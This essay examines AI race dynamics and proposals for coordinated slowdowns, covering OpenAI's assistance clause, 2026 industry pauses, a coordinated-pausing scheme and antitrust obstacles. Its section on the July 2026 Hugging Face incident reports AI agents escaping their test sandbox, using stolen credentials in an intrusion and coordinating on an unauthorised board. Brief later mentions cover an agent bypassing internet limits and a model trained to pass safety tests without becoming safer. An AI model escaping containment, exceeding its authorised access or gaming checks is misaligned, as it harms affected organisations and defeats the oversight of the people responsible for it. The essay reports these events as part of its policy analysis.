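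The case with full information also shows whose withdrawal would help. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.9, 1.6 and 1.0, with full enmity. The leader is 0.3 ahead, so its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the second team withdraws, the lead grows to 0.9 and the risk drops to 10%. If the third withdraws instead, the risk stays at 70%. If the third team's capability were 1.5, the second team's withdrawal would reduce the risk only to 60%. So OpenAI's promise would do the most good if OpenAI were a close second and everyone else were far behind.

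These percentages come from a simplified model, so they are not estimates of real risk. In the model, the teams all feel the same enmity, draw their capabilities independently from the same range and settle into equilibrium, and there is no regulator. A merger only reduces the number of teams by one, whereas a real merger would also combine the two teams' skills and equipment.

Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that safety always slows development. A commenter in LessWrong's *AI arms race* discussion objected that developers need some safety for their systems to be effective in the real world. That is true of faults that customers notice, but less so of a system that behaves well until it is powerful. The second assumption is that the race ends with the first AI. If second and third builders follow, their precautions matter too, and a company that gives up building altogether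 removes a later risk that the model leaves out.

### Whether the promise still stands

Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was at OpenAI when Microsoft first invested there in 2019. He gave Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a ranked list of safety demands, the first of which was to preserve the clause, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing in June, Amodei discovered that it gave Microsoft the power to block any merger. The New Yorker reported this in a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces in *OpenAI #16*. OpenAI could still have lent a rival its staff, but Microsoft could have stopped the two from merging, which would have been the fullest form of assistance.

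OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) still cites the clause, presenting it and a cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to give the company the right incentives. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider interests other than its shareholders'.

OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the new company must publish the Charter as the principles by which it will carry out its mission. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several advocates, welcomes this as a renewed commitment to stop and assist. But it points out that the clause does not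 legally bind the company, because it is not in the certificate of incorporation. The clause had more legal weight before. According to *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the old operating agreement put the Charter's principles above any obligation to make a profit.

On 26 April 2026 Altman published a new set of principles without the clause. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website, clause included, on 24 June, so the promise appears to stand formally, despite a Euronews (2026) report that OpenAI would no longer step aside. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expects periods in which OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. But a company can do that and then resume competing. Tech Brew reports that insiders say the Charter no longer guides what OpenAI does.

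OpenAI's leaders have also changed how they talk about competition. Greg Brockman, its president, once said that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. In April 2026 Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" and wrote that nobody should have the ring. In September he warned against letting any single lab accumulate outsized power, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. On 30 November he and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that competition helps to prevent a concentration of power. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, they want many companies to succeed, with shared safety standards so that the careful ones do not fall behind.

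This is a serious objection to merging projects. If OpenAI put its people and chips behind the leader, the leader would be harder for anyone to restrain, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model any safe AI is a success, whatever its owner does with it. Shared standards could in principle reduce the risk without reducing the number of developers, by setting a minimum level of safety for all of them. But the standards would have to be enforceable, because in the model every team gains by being slightly less safe than the others.

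It is hard to tell whether a rival has already met the Charter's conditions. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to disclose how it would apply the clause, but did not claim that a rival had met the conditions. Anthropic is the obvious candidate. METR estimates that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before, but this does not show that Anthropic will probably have AGI within two years, let alone before OpenAI. Someone who expects AGI by 2028 could reasonably argue that a rival has met the conditions, and OpenAI could just as easily reject that argument under the clause as written.

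### What investors stand to lose

Giving up the race would destroy much of what a company's shareholders had paid for. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would have turned the money into debt unless it became a more conventional business. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. A stock-market listing would increase the pressure to make money, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* warns.

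The agreement with California offers some protection. On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If standing aside for a safer rival counts as such an issue, the directors can't refuse to do it because investors would lose money, but the Attorney General did not settle whether it counts. The nonprofit foundation that controls the company must also approve any sale of material assets, and must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control.

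But the foundation has its own financial stake in the company. At the restructuring it held 26%, worth about $130 billion, and it will receive more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this may give it a reason to favour speed. Nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who answered Yudkowsky in 2022. He joined in September 2026.

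Microsoft is another obstacle, because it could still have the means to keep competing if OpenAI stopped. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude AGI, but since the restructuring they no longer do.

Nobody outside OpenAI is well placed to enforce the promise. California could go to court if OpenAI took the Charter down, but a judge would struggle to order the company to conclude that a rival is trustworthy and close to success. A firmer promise would name an independent panel to judge both matters and state in advance what investors would receive, perhaps shares in the joint project. Investors might accept such terms while they don't yet know which company will be ahead.

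OpenAI seems to be the only frontier developer to have promised this. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which Willison quotes, commits it to developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. That does not oblige Anthropic to help a competitor, so if OpenAI were ahead, Anthropic would be free to keep competing.

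## The 2026 pressure on developers to slow down together

If one company leaves the race, as OpenAI promised to do under certain conditions, the others can carry on. A joint slowdown would let each of the leading developers keep its place. In 2026 employees, politicians, campaigners and some of the companies' own leaders called for one, although no developer claimed to have full recursive self-improvement.

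### Anthropic's call for a joint pause

In 2023 Anthropic committed unilaterally to pause training larger models, or delay their release, whenever it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Because the leading American companies were only months apart, Anthropic could usually argue that it had no such lead.

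On 4 June, Anthropic wrote in *When AI Builds Itself* that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". It conceded that one company pausing alone would be easier to arrange, but thought this would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, Anthropic wanted several well-resourced developers to agree on what would start and end a pause, who would oversee it and how each could confirm that the others had stopped.

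Anthropic left all of these points open and promised to discuss them with governments, researchers and rivals. It suggested the arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. But inspectors would find it harder to identify a forbidden training run than to count missiles, because the run may look much like any other work in a data centre.

In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine. He also thought a slowdown was impossible, if only because Elon Musk, who runs xAI, would never agree. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing a few days earlier, which added to the suspicion. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, dismisses the June offer as a pledge Anthropic will never have to keep, because at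 least one rival will always refuse.

Anthropic gave up nothing when it made the offer. The offer may still be useful, because if every developer publicly makes the same one, none can use the others' unwillingness as an excuse, and they can move on to discussing the terms. It is also consistent with the February change, since in both cases Anthropic assumed that a developer does little good by stopping alone.

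### The Hugging Face attack and the July letter

In July, OpenAI was testing two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, on a cybersecurity benchmark. Agents running on these models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape their isolated test environment and reach the internet. They then used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own tests.

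METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack and that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. OpenAI had announced in July that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype, which it had never meant to release.

The attack showed that a leading developer could fail to notice what hundreds of its own agents were doing. Those agents were not building a better AI, but such a failure would be more dangerous if they were designing their successors. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, told Nolan it would be "insane" to hand the process over to a system that was not clearly aligned.

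On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support international work on the technical tools and rules "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

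*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list posted by a user called akrolsmir, lists 1,134 signatories on the first day. Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Almost a quarter signed anonymously, so some may have feared consequences at work.

Seventy signatories added public comments, and these differ widely:

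- Danny Sawyer of Google thinks that pacing AI will be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He signed because he would prefer a planned attempt to a panicked one.
- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take and hopes that they will not be excessive.
- John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like developers to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved.
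- His colleague Luke Drago fears that many plans for a pause would put AI in a few hands.
- Brandon Houghton of OpenAI warns that rules for public models alone would push the most advanced work out of sight.
- Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thinks that the world may soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.

Even the signatories meant different things by "slowing down". According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. On that reading, developers could keep accelerating for some time before they had to hold back. This many people could sign because they only had to agree that the tools should exist, not on when to use them.

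### Amodei's three steps

On 4 September, in a letter from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked the developers to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing their work. A week later, Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading developers, according to a Bloomberg report that Slashdot summarises in *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026).

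On 12 September Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By pacing he means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and having outsiders confirm that they have done so. Training would continue. He says he changed his mind because AI's growing role in building AI had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents might do together. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

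He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. With current models, researchers could make good use of another year or two.

He proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access close to an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
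2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination may be illegal without government support.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step does not slow anyone down, though it could make a later promise to slow down easier to check. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that Altman agreed within days that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised the same access at OpenAI, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Altman also said that OpenAI would not wait for Congress and that pacing did not mean stopping (Constantin, *Sam Altman*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had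 delayed a model over safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the best-known pause letter of 2023, wanted more. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), its policy director, Mark Brakel, repeated a demand by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, that countries press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have made it safe. Brakel also warned governments not to shield the companies from liability in return for their cooperation.

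It is unclear what companies would have to give up. A limit on RSI, broadly defined, would apply to the coding agents that their researchers use every day, while a limit on full RSI alone would not require them to give up anything for now. A useful rule would have to fall in between, such as a cap on the share of research that AI may carry out from start to finish.

### What the companies held back

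OpenAI and Anthropic did stop or delay some of their work in 2026.

| When | Company | What it held back | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of its Mythos model | The model was very good at finding software flaws |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release (two weeks); its largest planned run (until 28 August) | The Hugging Face attack |
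| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests; riskier kinds of reinforcement learning (several weeks) | Its own models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | An agent in training had got past internet restrictions |
| October | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks |
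| November to January | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model (at least six weeks) | No incident; the company wanted better security and alignment |

In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the companies' August measures. The Press Trust of India gives OpenAI's explanation of the September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, and Reuters reports the cancelled release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

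Each company chose its own dates, and none made its pause depend on a rival's. Most of the measures, though not Anthropic's delay of its next model, followed an incident or a bad test result, which gives a company its own reasons to stop and make repairs. Two of the measures only kept a finished model from the public, which does little to slow self-improvement because the company can still use it in its own research.

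Outsiders also find it hard to check how much a developer has lost by pausing. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pre-training or will see the day it begins. The blog still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its registration statement, where a false claim carries legal risk. Amodei says that Anthropic probably gave up a large part of its several-month lead by holding back Mythos. OpenAI says that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Neither company has published figures that would let others test these claims.

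Meanwhile, developers kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more models on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month. According to Freedom Bunker's partisan article *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In September, a Google manager had spoken of early signs of recursive self-improvement.

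ABC News (2026), in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says*, contrasted Amodei's call to slow down with METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The contrast is a little unfair, because METR mostly measured progress from before the essay, and a slowdown in training takes months to show in finished models. But there is no public evidence yet that frontier development as a whole has slowed.

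### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei wants outside evaluators because Anthropic writes its own risk reports. These run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he writes (quoted in Brittney Ball, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, 2026). The evaluators would check that a company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help to assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a company can ask evaluators it invited voluntarily to leave, because they lack bank supervisors' legal authority.

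By the end of November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls the original commitment excellent but thinks the companies have not fully kept it. He writes that they let evaluators in but, to protect trade secrets, withhold some of what an employee could see.

METR's assessment of Anthropic shows one compromise. Anthropic could redact the report, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and to say whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR was also free to publish its main conclusions about risk.

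Checks by an outside evaluator may be enough for a joint slowdown. Rivals would need to know only whether Anthropic had kept to the agreed limits, and an evaluator could confirm that without revealing how the company trains its models. Rivals would have to trust the evaluator's word, though, and evaluators who need a company's permission to return may hesitate to accuse it of cheating.

### The White House Accord

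On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it morally binding.

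Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sees it as support for steps like his embedded evaluators. It also extends the idea of outside scrutiny to Meta and xAI, which had promised less than Anthropic and OpenAI. But controls, auditors and committees do not limit how fast a company may develop AI, and a company that ignores them risks only embarrassment. In the same November essay, Amodei calls for legislation, including a compulsory waiting period before a new model may help build the next.

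### OpenAI's proposed limits

Altman and Brockman published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's, in their 30 November essay defending competition. They suggest two shared standards. The first is a limit on how much smarter than people AI may become, which society could raise over time. The second would require developers to show that their safeguards are good enough before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the test at the first threshold would mainly be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

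To set the thresholds, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. If *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Models work with pieces of words, but the principle is the same.

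OpenAI has decided to publish its perplexity over time, although the figures are commercially sensitive. Publishing them would give rivals and governments a number to follow, which few other proposals do. The figures would be comparable across companies only if every company used the same text and none had trained on it. Perplexity may also miss important progress. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes in his post on pacing, thinks recent gains came mostly from later training on long tasks. Such training can make a model far more capable without making it better at predicting ordinary text.

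OpenAI complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. It says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. The Canadian writer Stephen Downes thinks the essay is a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He has a point as long as nobody has put a number on any threshold. Altman calls it a high-level idea whose details will matter.

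### How pressure could change a company's decision

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, yet all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Outside pressure is meant to make continuing less attractive to each company, or slowing down more attractive.

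The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving denies that this is a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the danger is now so great that a company should stop alone, which would also make it easier for others to follow. Suppose, for illustration, that a company values staying in the race at 10 and a disaster at −100. If its work adds 5 percentage points to the risk of disaster, it loses 5 on average and gains 10, so it continues. If its work adds 15 points, it loses 15 on average and should stop even if nobody else does. But this calculation should count only the risk the company itself adds, which is smaller if its rivals would soon make the same mistake anyway. In August, Mowshowitz did not agree with Irving, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

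Employees can make it harder for developers to continue because experienced researchers are hard to replace. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, who signed the July letter, resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Few others are known to have done the same. The July letter put little pressure on management, since several managers signed it and its request was addressed to Washington. The letter may have made it easier for Altman and Amodei to call for a slowdown in September, but the Hugging Face attack also happened in July, so nobody can separate the two effects.

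Amodei has more confidence in recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He says after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name the practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about how much the practice matters to candidates.

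This method suits practices that a rival can copy without giving up much. A slowdown is harder, because a company that slows down may lose its lead, and Amodei concedes that the leading company has the most influence on the others. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators shows that companies do copy one another, but that promise did not require OpenAI to delay training any model.

Investors mostly push against slowing down. Anthropic warned them in its registration statement that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. It went public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). When Amodei announced eleven days later that the next model would be delayed, the shares rose by about 7%. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence that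 investors welcomed the delay, though they evidently did not panic. They might react differently if a delay drove away Anthropic's customers.

Public opinion puts pressure on developers mainly through politicians. In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, quoting their companies' promises to stop and threatening action in the Senate if they did not. OpenAI had promised in 2025 that if a model reached a "critical" level of danger, it would halt development until strong safeguards were in place. In August it decided that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level. It tightened its controls and began releasing the model on 3 September. That may satisfy the wording of the promise, but OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were strong enough.

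Governments can also impose restrictions without any agreement among the companies. Nolan reports that earlier in the summer Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that American officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These orders restricted who could use finished models, but the developers could keep training new ones.

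## A scheme for coordinated pauses, and competition law

When Anthropic called for a joint pause in June 2026, it left open what would start and end the pause and who would check. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) offers a partial answer, suggesting that all frontier developers stop certain work whenever one of them finds a sufficiently dangerous capability in a model. A test result would start each pause, whereas the well-known open letter of the same year called for everyone to stop for six months regardless of test results.

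### The five steps

1. Developers or outside evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model "fails", meaning that it has such a capability, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops work on similar models, releases none of them, restricts access to those already on sale and publishes no related research.
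3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. During the pause, the first developer isolates the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and prepares controls, such as a gradual release.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold. Alaga and Schuett suggest making this stricter than the threshold that started the pause, with harder and more varied tests.

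Alaga and Schuett do not set either threshold or define "similar" and "related". A broad definition of "similar" could stop most frontier development after one bad result, while a narrow one would let a rival continue because its model has a slightly different design. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but those experts may not agree on which capabilities are sufficiently dangerous.

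### Four versions

The scheme could rest on public pressure, a contract, a shared auditor or a law.

| | Voluntary pausing | Pausing agreement | Mutual auditor | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What commits the developers? | Public pressure | A contract with one another | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | A law |
| Who tells the others? | The developer, by publishing its results | The developer whose model failed | The auditor | The regulator |
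| Who checks compliance? | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers and the public | The other developers | The auditor | The regulator |
| Who decides when to resume? | Each developer | The developers together | The auditor | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett like the voluntary version least, though it is the easiest to start. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 went no further than the scheme's second step, because no rival had to stop when they did. A contract adds penalties, but a developer could pay them and continue development. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could also make pausing a condition of membership.

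Alaga and Schuett think the mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what would be effective and what developers might accept. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could do the job, ARC Evals, which has since become METR. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 suggests that developers will give an auditor access, but METR has no power to stop a training run there. In the long run, Alaga and Schuett want a legal duty, with a regulator that can investigate and impose fines. They warn that such a law would take time and that developers might lobby to weaken it.

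### An example with three developers

Suppose developers A and B have hired the same auditor and agreed on a threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it can complete half of a set of month-long research projects without help. A's model does this. B is two months behind A. A third developer, C, is four months behind and has not signed the agreement.

| | What it learns | What it must stop |
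|---|---|---|
| A | The full test results | Training and releasing this model and similar ones; publishing related research |
| B | That a rival's model has crossed the threshold, and enough about the model to recognise similar ones | The same work on its own similar models, although none of them has failed |
| C | Nothing, unless the news becomes public | Nothing |

If C keeps working at its usual pace, it catches up with B after two months and with A after four. A would still be one month ahead of C after a three-month pause, but after five months C would be a month ahead, with a model that the auditor has never tested. A and B would therefore want to resume within four months, whether or not A's model was safe by then.

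Alaga and Schuett hope public pressure would influence developers who had not signed. They also suggest that cloud companies could write pauses into their terms of service and cut off computing power, but this would not affect C if it owned its data centres.

The scheme has another gap, because Alaga and Schuett wrote mainly about models that become dangerous once the public can use them. A model that automates research is most useful to A inside the company, where it could design its own successor during the pause. Isolating the model would make this harder, but the scheme needs an explicit ban on using it for research. Alaga and Schuett think developers should arguably stop related research as well as its publication, though they are less sure of this. Without such a rule, A could improve its methods for three months and then make a sudden leap in capability when training resumes. Even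 safety research can make models more capable, so Alaga and Schuett propose limiting the data and computing power for it during a pause.

B has to give up months of work because of a result it cannot check itself, so it must trust the auditor. It may also suspect a false alarm. Alaga and Schuett worry that a leading developer could trigger a pause dishonestly to hold back its competitors. A would have little reason to do this while C could overtake it, but if C had signed too, a pause would protect A's position in the market.

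A could also avoid the trigger by training its model to pass the tests without making it any safer. Keeping the test questions secret would make this harder. The auditor would also have to confirm that the model A releases is the one it tested, which it could do by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights. Every later update would require another check.

### Why an agreement may be illegal

A and B are each free to slow down on their own, but agreeing to do it together raises a legal problem under American competition (antitrust) law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

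Any baker in a town is free to bake less bread, but if all the bakers agree to bake a third less, customers will probably pay more. Such an agreement is an output restriction, and an agreement to develop fewer or slower AI models could count as one too.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", which means weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds, including price-fixing and plain output restrictions, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, warns that no safety justification is likely to save a slowdown that a court treats as illegal per se.

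A coordinated pause might also fail under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, takes the case as a warning that courts are unlikely to accept that competition itself is too dangerous for one industry.

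Felstead concedes that a court might be more lenient with a pause that follows a failed test, because the risks are catastrophic and fall mostly on people who never bought the product. The engineers' ban also applied to every project, safe or unsafe, whereas Alaga and Schuett's pause would apply only to models like the one that failed. But a company that relied on this difference could face years of litigation. Customers who win an antitrust case receive three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

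Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) on 18 September 2026. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed Amodei's call for pacing, and that slower progress will make subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that each company may slow down on its own. The public statements are weak evidence of a deal because they set no dates or limits, and a signed contract to pause would be much stronger evidence.

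### Which designs carry the most risk

Felstead considers a voluntary pause fairly safe, because without an agreement there is no case under Section 1. A pausing contract carries the most risk, since the developers promise one another to restrict what they supply. He places the mutual auditor in between, because developers A and B would have contracts only with the auditor, but a court could still object that A's failed test keeps B's product off the market.

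Firm commitments, notices, checks and penalties make a pause more reliable, but in court they would help prove that the companies had an agreement. Alaga and Schuett advise developers to make their commitments independently, to report dangerous capabilities without mentioning plans to pause, and not to retaliate against developers that stay out. But if A and B follow this advice, neither can be sure that the other will stop. They also could not safely organise a boycott of C.

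How companies describe an agreement may also matter. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have put themselves in a difficult position by talking about a slowdown, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. They could have agreed on shared safety procedures that delayed releases as a side effect. This would fit the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which is more lenient towards restrictions that support a legitimate joint project. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, believes that the doctrine protects agreements to prevent a catastrophe. That argument is stronger for a delay while companies carry out a joint test than for a pause meant mainly to gain time.

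Uncertainty about the law may already discourage cooperation. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 that covered only released models. Antitrust concerns may be one reason the companies left out unreleased ones, though trade secrets are another obvious explanation.

### What the government could do under existing law

A binding order would be the simplest solution, because companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Felstead thinks a statute requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem. Congress has not passed such a statute. In November, Representative Lori Trahan proposed letting federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026).

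An informal request from the government would protect the companies much less. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court replied that tacit approval gave them no immunity.

The companies could instead ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. They would describe their plan in advance, and the department would say whether it currently intended to challenge the plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads the antitrust division, has said any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting. But as Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains, such guidance covers only the agencies' own actions. Private parties could still sue, though the guidance might persuade a judge.

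General guidance has the same limit. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. That helps an AI developer that wants to warn others about a flaw, but it does not settle whether developers may agree on the pace of development. The agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on new ones in February 2026. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to include safe harbours for AI safety, meaning kinds of cooperation they would promise not to challenge.

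The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures more protection. Courts must judge them by the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government in time are liable only for actual damages, not triple damages. A and B could use the act to set up a joint safety laboratory. But the act generally does not cover agreements that restrict a member's research outside the venture, as a pause would.

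Alaga and Schuett point to Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which the US government used during the COVID-19 pandemic. It lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies to help meet a threat to national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work.

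Section 708 is probably the strongest existing tool, because it could protect even a detailed pausing contract without a new law. But the president would have to accept that slowing American AI development serves national defence, and in September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

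### The exemption proposed in 2026

In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an exemption from competition law that would cover joint pauses. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies share information about serious AI risks and agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, use or release of AI. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department first, but would not need its approval.

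The bill counts self-improving AI as one of these risks only if it creates a substantial risk of certain other harms, including weapons of mass destruction, failures of critical infrastructure, loss of control and misuse by hostile states. A and B therefore could not rely on the automation threshold alone. They would also have to explain how A's model could lead to one of these harms.

If someone sued them, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that all but an insubstantial part of their purpose was to reduce the risk. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop the pause by showing that it was likely to increase the overall risk. This might be easy to show if the pause gave the lead to a careless C.

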